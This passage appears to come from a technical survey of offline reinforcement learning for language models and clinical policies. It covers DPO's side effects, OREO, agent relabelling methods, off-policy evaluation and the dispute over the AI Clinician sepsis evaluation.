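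Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of answers that the network represents similarly. Training moves the network's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. When the two words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may point towards a word with the opposite meaning. They used this finding to score how similar the answers in each pair are. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding ordinary imitation of the preferred answers.

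*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred answers also fall on test prompts. The problem may matter for mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution often differ in only a few symbols. But in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained with DPO on mathematics while continuing to generate new answers, and the preferred answers did not become much less likely. Adding imitation brought no benefit.

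### Learning a value function from final answers

OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization), Wang and colleagues' own method, restores credit for single steps by training a value network $V$ alongside the policy. Both should satisfy

$$V(s_t)=R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

at every token $t$ of every recorded answer. DPO uses this equation only at the start of the answer. OREO trains the value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, then adjusts the probability of each token to reduce the same difference.

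If the terms in $\beta$ are small, the push on a token is roughly $R-V(s_t)$, the final result minus the expected one. Suppose the value before some step is 0.8. If the step is sound, 80% of the recorded solutions that include it are correct, and the pushes average $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. If the step contains an error and only 40% are correct, the average is $0.4\times0.2-0.6\times0.8=-0.4$. OREO therefore discourages the error and has almost no net effect on the sound step, even though both appear in right and wrong solutions. Since no text repeats exactly, this works only if the networks generalise across different wordings of the same step.

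In one example, the value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 when a solution added up a girl's money incorrectly. The trained policy's probabilities, which DPO would use as an implicit value, changed much less in response to the mistake.

Wang and colleagues trained two mathematics models on their own answers to problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (competition level). They also trained a 2-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using five recorded attempts at each training task. The figures are percentages of test problems solved or tasks completed. "New rooms" are environments that were not in the training data.

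| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

OREO beat rejection sampling by about 2 points in mathematics, a small but consistent lead. In ALFWorld's new rooms it led by 10 points, completing 14 more of the 134 tasks. DPO did no better than rejection sampling on any of the mathematics tests, although it also trained on the wrong answers.

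Wang and colleagues also tested step credit more directly by training the policy with the equation only at the start of each answer, as DPO does. Accuracy fell on both mathematics datasets. Treating each line of reasoning, rather than each token, as one action worked about as well as the standard version.

The details of the method also matter. Wang and colleagues implemented DQO, a closely related algorithm that lacks some of OREO's stabilising terms, and used it to train the 1.5B model on the same data. The model scored 75.1 on GSM8K and 49.4 on MATH, about the same as with rejection sampling. A value function learned from outcomes alone is therefore not enough to beat simple imitation. It also requires more computation, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that the computation OREO needs grows with the length of the text.

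After training, the value network can also compare several possible next steps while the model is solving a problem and keep the best. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy by 17.9% relative to the model's normal output, but it required generating many more steps.

### Agents with few successes

Rejection sampling keeps only successful runs, so it discards most of the data when agents usually fail. *AgentHER* (2026) reports a loss of 60–75%. Its method applies goal relabelling to text. A language model reads a failed run and writes an instruction that the run did fulfil, and other models check that the two match. Training on the relabelled runs improved results by 7.6–11.4% over training on successes alone. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost about three dollars.

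*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without success labels. If an agent was asked to move all overdue tasks to a new page but only created the page, AgentBrew changes the instruction to "create a page for overdue tasks". It then scores each action by how much reading that action and the tool's reply changes the log probability that a language model assigns to the new instruction. This credit resembles RUDDER's differences between predictions, except that RUDDER predicts the return and AgentBrew predicts the instruction. AgentBrew then trains a model to imitate actions in proportion to their credit, ignoring those with negative credit.

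AgentBrew trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on one recorded batch of the model's own runs on GitHub, Notion and a PostgreSQL database. Average task completion rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. Training the model to imitate all the runs raised completion to 10.3%, and training it to imitate only the runs that a language-model judge approved raised it to 12.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 77 tasks in which the original model completed 7, the model trained on approved runs completed 9 and the AgentBrew model completed 15, so the improvement amounts to only a few tasks.

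The credit also measures how much an action reveals about the task rather than how much it helped. Writing the new page reveals nearly everything, while a search that found the right workspace may reveal little, even though the task would have failed without it.

Other methods are only partly offline. *COBALT* (2026) trains a model to write code over several rounds of feedback. It takes unfinished conversations from a fixed dataset, has the model write one new reply to each, and scores that reply immediately. This avoids running whole conversations during training, but it requires a way to score new code.

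### When the recorded answers go stale

As a model improves, answers it wrote earlier become less useful for training it. For example, if it has stopped forgetting minus signs, training on old answers with missing minus signs helps little, and the dataset contains no examples of its newer mistakes.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect by varying how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote new answers during DPO training. A checker marked the mathematics answers, and for general requests a separate reward model chose the best and worst of several answers. The first three columns show accuracy on mathematics tests. The last shows how often a language-model judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, after adjusting for length.

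| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| DPO, answers written once before training | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new answers from a model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | not reported |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, updated every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
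| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half the improvement of online DPO. But generating new answers every 100 steps closed the gap in mathematics, so the model needs fairly recent data rather than constant interaction. There were only 1,000 prompts for general requests, and the model finished them in 32 steps, so a full run of 1,500 steps could go through the same answers about 47 times.

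Lu and colleagues expect stale data to matter less for a model that is already strong, because training changes it only slightly. They made between three and four passes over their data and did not test whether new answers would have helped. OREO also benefited from fresh data, and its accuracy kept rising over three rounds that each used new answers from the latest model. Rejection sampling had begun to level off by the third round.

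### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A final answer can be right by luck, or because two errors cancel. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses correctly on 22.5% of the set, so more than two-thirds of its right answers are guesses. Rejection sampling would teach the model to imitate the invented reasoning that came with those guesses. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training data for this reason. They also removed proofs, which a program cannot check by comparing final answers.

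*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared labels on each reasoning step with labels on the final answer alone. On grade-school problems, the two led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Among solutions with correct final answers, the best system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

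In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to MATH problems. A reward model trained on step labels was better at choosing the best of many solutions to each problem than one trained on final answers. Its choices were correct for 78% of a sample of test problems. The comparison only tested choosing between finished solutions, so it doesn't show that step labels would help train a better policy from fixed data.

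### Step rewards calculated from final answers

Because human step labels are expensive, many researchers estimate them from outcomes. They stop a solution after some step, have a model with policy $\mu$ finish it several times, and calculate the fraction of final answers that are right. This fraction estimates $Q^\mu$, the expected outcome of taking that step and then following $\mu$.

Jia and colleagues prove that using $Q^\mu$ as a reward for each step can lead to the wrong policy. The advantage, $A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$, does not have this problem, because it measures only what the step changed.

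In the counterexample, a solver first picks method X or Y, then carries it out well or badly. The policy $\mu$ picks X and would carry out either method badly. The table gives each solution's true score and the total reward it would receive over both steps.

| Solution | True score | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, done well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| X, done badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
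| Y, done well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Y, done badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

With $Q^\mu$ as the reward, Y looks like the best choice, but it loses a third of a point. Y looks best because the half point that even a bad solver earns with it is counted twice, once when the solver picks Y and again when it finishes. The advantages add up to the true score in every row. In general, a policy's expected total advantage equals its true expected return minus that of $\mu$. Since the return of $\mu$ is fixed, total advantage ranks policies in the same order as true return. This holds for any $\mu$, even a poor one like this.

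The proof assumes that advantages are accurate in every situation a new policy might reach, which is again a demanding condition for text. Because advantages depend only on final results, they also do not reveal faulty reasoning that reliably produces the right answer.

Estimating the value of intermediate steps with rollouts requires generating new completions from the middle of recorded solutions. For mathematics, this takes only a known answer and considerable computing time. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used 100 GPU-hours on such estimates for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per solution. For an agent that edits live databases, every rollout would change real data. OREO avoids rollouts by fitting its value network to the recorded outcomes, but the accuracy of its estimates then depends on how well the network generalises.

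RREDCoT uses a reference solution to estimate the credit for each step without generating new completions. It splits the model's reasoning into segments and, after each one, calculates how likely the model is to write the reference answer and the reference solution. A segment's credit is the increase in these probabilities. This applies RUDDER's principle with the language model itself as the predictor.

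Ielanskyi and colleagues tested RREDCoT only in online training, where a 4-billion-parameter model kept writing new solutions. Scores are percentages:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests, but it used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and GRPO might have closed part of the gap with the same amount. RREDCoT can also give sound steps little credit when a problem has several good solutions, because progress along a valid route that differs from the reference may not make the reference solution any more likely.

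## Estimating how good a policy is from logged outcomes

A policy is harder to test on held-out data than a prediction model, because the policy would have changed what happened next and the records show only where the old decisions led. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that policies have no equivalent of an evaluation dataset. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from the behaviour policy's runs, but the estimate is usually much less precise when each run has only one score.

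### Reweighting the recorded runs

*Trajectory importance sampling* needs only the total score of each run. It averages the recorded scores, giving extra weight to runs that the new policy $\pi$ would produce more often than the behaviour policy $\mu$ did:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,h}\mid s_{i,h})}{\mu(a_{i,h}\mid s_{i,h})}$$

Given the current state and action, the chance of each next state is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the weight $w_i$. The score $R_i$ can depend on the run in any way, because the formula never divides it among the steps. The estimate is correct on average if $\mu$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take, and if the state includes everything that influenced both the recorded choices and the outcome. When people made those choices, the evaluator must also estimate $\mu$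 from the data.

Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random for 10 steps, and the new policy always takes the same one. A recorded run matches the new policy throughout with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Matching runs get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero, so only about ten runs in a dataset of 10,000 have nonzero weight. If the new policy succeeds half the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 0.23 and can exceed 1.

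*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. In this example it gives the success rate among the matching runs, which lowers the standard error to about 0.16. But it is biased in small samples, and it still needs too many runs when tasks are long. With 20 steps, the same precision would take about ten million runs. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the weighted version can need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to reduce its squared error by a constant factor.

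The largest possible weight is the trajectory concentrability coefficient, so this method is practical when the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes the new policy's action 90% of the time, about 35% of 10-step runs match the new policy at every step.

### What per-step rewards would add

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it. *Per-decision importance sampling* uses this fact to weight each reward only by the actions up to that step:

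$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}\right)r_{i,h}$$

In the 10-step example, half of the runs now help to estimate the first reward and a quarter help with the second. Only the last reward must be estimated solely from the 1 run in 1,024 that matches at every step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives conditions under which the variance of this estimator grows at most polynomially with the horizon, while the variance of whole-run weighting grows exponentially.

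If the only reward comes at the end, every term except the last is zero, so the formula reduces to trajectory importance sampling and loses its advantage.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a fitted value function and use the weights only to correct its errors. With a terminal reward, the corrections at earlier steps compare one fitted value with the next, and only runs that match the evaluated policy to the end contribute an observed outcome. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that these estimators still depend on the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of runs with substantial weight.

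### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the weights by repeatedly fitting a function $Q$ to the recorded steps, using the Bellman equation for the new policy. After many rounds, the average of $Q(s_1,\pi(s_1))$ over the recorded starting states estimates the policy's return, where $\pi(s_1)$ is the new policy's first action.

FQE propagates a terminal reward backwards from the last step, as in training. A logged run no longer has to match the new policy from start to end. It helps to estimate any step where it reaches a state that the new policy would also visit and takes the same action, whatever happened before. However, FQE is biased because it can accumulate errors like other TD methods and must extrapolate the values of actions missing from the data.

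FQE also requires the final state to determine the score. In the earlier example of the arm and the cup, with the totals recorded at the last step, FQE estimates a value of 1.5 for both the clean and the clumsy approach. Trajectory importance sampling gives the correct values, 2 for the clean approach and 1 for the clumsy one.

Reading a policy's value directly from the $Q$ function used to train it takes less computation but is unreliable. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens in which FQE's ranking of policies correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking, while direct $Q$ estimates stayed below 0.3. In Rhee's own data on stroke patients, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

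### Grading a policy with a learned reward

If a run's score is a sum of hidden per-step rewards, return decomposition can estimate those rewards, which makes it possible to use the lower-variance methods that need them. The error bound by Jia and colleagues supports this in principle, provided the logged data has good coverage. But if the policy was trained on the same fitted rewards, the evaluation is circular, because any overestimate the policy learned to exploit also inflates its estimated value.

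On the earlier map with routes through M and N, the policy chose a route with an estimated return of 4 and a true return of 3 because the reward was faulty. Evaluating the policy with the same reward gives 4 again, even if we know exactly how the robot moves.

One remedy is to set aside some labelled trajectories, fit a second reward model to them and use it only for grading. The second model will probably not repeat overestimates that arose by chance in the first. The held-out trajectories can also test the first model directly. On the map, this test could reveal that the faulty reward predicts a return of 5 for the recorded run T → N → G, whose true return is 4. If the labels only rank the runs, the test cannot reveal the error, because the faulty reward still ranks every recorded run correctly.

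A separate model cannot add information that is missing from the data. If the dataset contains only AA and BB, two reward models may agree about AB because they extrapolate in the same way. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence.

Trajectory importance sampling on held-out runs is a more independent check because it uses the recorded scores and no reward model. When too few runs match the policy for importance sampling, evaluators can at least compare the learned reward's totals with the real scores of the runs closest to what the policy would do. The wrong-reward controls described earlier can show whether the feedback mattered, but offline they also require a trustworthy evaluation.

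### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions. They divided each stay into 4-hour steps, grouped patients' measurements into 750 states, and combined five dose levels of each treatment into 25 actions. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 otherwise.

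The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 versions of a policy, each built from a random 80% of the data and evaluated on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling. The version with the highest 95% lower confidence bound was then tested on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

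Converting these values to death rates makes the gain look implausibly large. The discount factor was 0.99 and runs in the original data averaged about 14 steps, so survival was worth about 88 at the start of a typical run. The doctors' value then corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and the AI Clinician's value corresponds to about 2%. Without discounting, the AI Clinician's value would correspond to about 8%, which would still halve the number of deaths. Komorowski and colleagues write that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

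The estimate probably rested on few patients. To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time. Over 14 steps, this policy follows every recommendation 87% of the time, so on average 87% of the total weight goes to patients whose treatment matched the recommendation at every step.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, counted the matching patients in a similar experiment on the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 received every treatment the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

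The patients whose treatment matches the policy can also differ from the rest. In one test by Gottesman and colleagues, the policy that seemed best was never to treat anyone. Its estimate came only from patients who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels were small compared with the largest doses given. Patients whose doses were far from the recommended ones were therefore mostly very sick, whatever the policy recommended.

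### The dispute over the evaluation

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that withholding all drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling lets the AI Clinician avoid being judged on hard cases. If a patient died despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the AI Clinician's if its recommendations differed from the care given. They also criticised the lack of short-term rewards. When they rebuilt the method with data from 5,366 patients, it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

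Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the rebuilt model used different data and methods, and that a single patient proves little. They defended the survival reward on the grounds that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. They also said the system was far from ready for clinical use.

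They explained the high score for withholding drugs by noting that its estimate included only the healthiest patients. They added that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The higher doses show that it was not simply a policy of withholding treatment. But the comparison with the doctors also assumes that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were as sick as the others, which the doses don't establish.

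Half of the estimates for the AI Clinician from resampled data fell between 84.3 and 87.7, but this narrow range doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. The range can be narrow even when a few survivors have nearly all the weight, because resampling them gives almost the same high value each time.

### Clinical evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use weighted importance sampling to evaluate sepsis treatment policies, and *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes it as one of the fundamental approaches. Rhee instead used FQE on data from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, because importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 0.21% of the patients.

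The reward in Rhee's main tests came mostly from a disability score three months after the stroke. When the reward also included a penalty for early deterioration, a CQL policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots appeared slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$). Rhee then predicted the outcome and the early deterioration from each patient's admission data and subtracted these predictions from the reward, which reduced the estimated improvement to 0.0025 ($p=0.29$).

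Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a number fixed at admission should not change the true difference between them. The drop suggests that FQE's estimate had counted differences in severity as effects of treatment. Admission data explained about 70% of the variation in disability, so a small error in estimating severity can be larger than the effect of a drug. The adjusted reward also left out extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may account for part of the drop. In a one-year test, the final rewards differed only in what Rhee subtracted, and the estimated improvement still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

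The records can also omit the reason a treatment stopped. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that the data then show doses falling in very sick patients, for whom guidelines call for higher doses, with no label to mark the move to comfort care. The abstract published by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) argues that FQE cannot detect policies that copy this pattern. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude such patients by removing those whose vasopressors had stopped and who died within 24 hours of the end of the data period.

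Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, compared FQE's estimates with true performance in 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Decisions in the simulation came at irregular times, but clinical researchers usually group records into fixed intervals. When Frost and colleagues grouped the data into 4-hour intervals, every trained policy did worse than the policy that had produced the data, but FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the ungrouped data. In real hospital records, grouping often made an insulin adjustment appear to come before the glucose reading that had prompted it.

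This experiment had rewards throughout each run, so it shows that even frequent rewards do not make an evaluation reliable if the data misrepresent the order of events. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that time steps of one or two hours gave the best overall performance and stability.

Other recent work tries to make policies easier to evaluate or compares several kinds of evidence:

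- *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) designs a policy with exact treatment probabilities, which importance sampling needs. The language model writes its explanation after the policy has chosen the treatment.
- *EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that agreement between importance sampling and a learned patient simulator is stronger evidence than either alone. Both can still share an error if they learn from records that omit the reason for a treatment.
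- *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses experts' ratings of treatment options as well as an estimated policy value. The ratings don't depend on matching runs, but they cannot show that an unusual treatment works better than experts expect.

Agreement with doctors is another common measure, which *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports for its sepsis policy. This measure can reveal strange recommendations, but a policy that always agreed with the doctors would not improve on their decisions.

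Few projects go on to test their policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three included a trial with people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

### Choosing a policy without running it

Most offline algorithms have settings, such as the strength of pessimism, that greatly affect the result. Researchers with a simulator can try many settings, run each resulting policy and report the best, as Gelo and colleagues did with RCI. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) says that most papers on offline reinforcement learning report results for the best settings without addressing how a user would find them. It adds that the original CQL experiments built on online algorithms already tuned for the same environments, so some information from the simulator entered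 the experiments before offline training began.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) compared two ways of choosing settings for the same algorithm. One was to run the policies, and the other was to apply a rule that needs only the training data and prefers low, stable value estimates. Running the policies led to better performance, so results obtained that way overstate what an offline user would get with this rule.

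*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results. Offline algorithms were sensitive to their settings, but a careful choice of algorithm and value-estimation method made it possible to rank policies reliably from fixed data. The chosen policies were close to the best available, even on difficult tasks with images and long horizons.

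But the evaluation method has its own settings, and tuning them would require another evaluator, a problem Zhang and Jiang (2021) call chicken-and-egg in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their selection method has no settings and worked on tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games. It did worse with continuous actions, where the value functions it compared were poor, so Zhang and Jiang combined it with off-policy evaluation. Rhee chose the strength of CQL's penalty partly by checking whether FQE's TD error stabilized. This check needs no simulator, but Park and colleagues' experiment with long chains showed that values can be badly wrong even when TD error is low.

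When the policy with the highest estimate is chosen, that estimate is also too high on average. Suppose 15 policies would each save 80% of patients, and each is estimated from a separate set of 25 patients. The highest of the 15 estimates will average about 93%. Choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each of 500 bounds has a 5% chance of being above its policy's true value, about 25 will be, and choosing the highest bound favours those.

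Testing on a fresh dataset that was not used in the selection removes this bias, which is why the AI Clinician's test at other hospitals was valuable. It does not remove errors caused by patterns that both datasets share, such as sicker patients receiving more treatment. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes leaving part of the choice to the user, who can adjust, while the policy is running, how far it may depart from the recorded behaviour. This suits a machine that an operator can watch and correct within minutes, but not a treatment whose result appears after 90 days.
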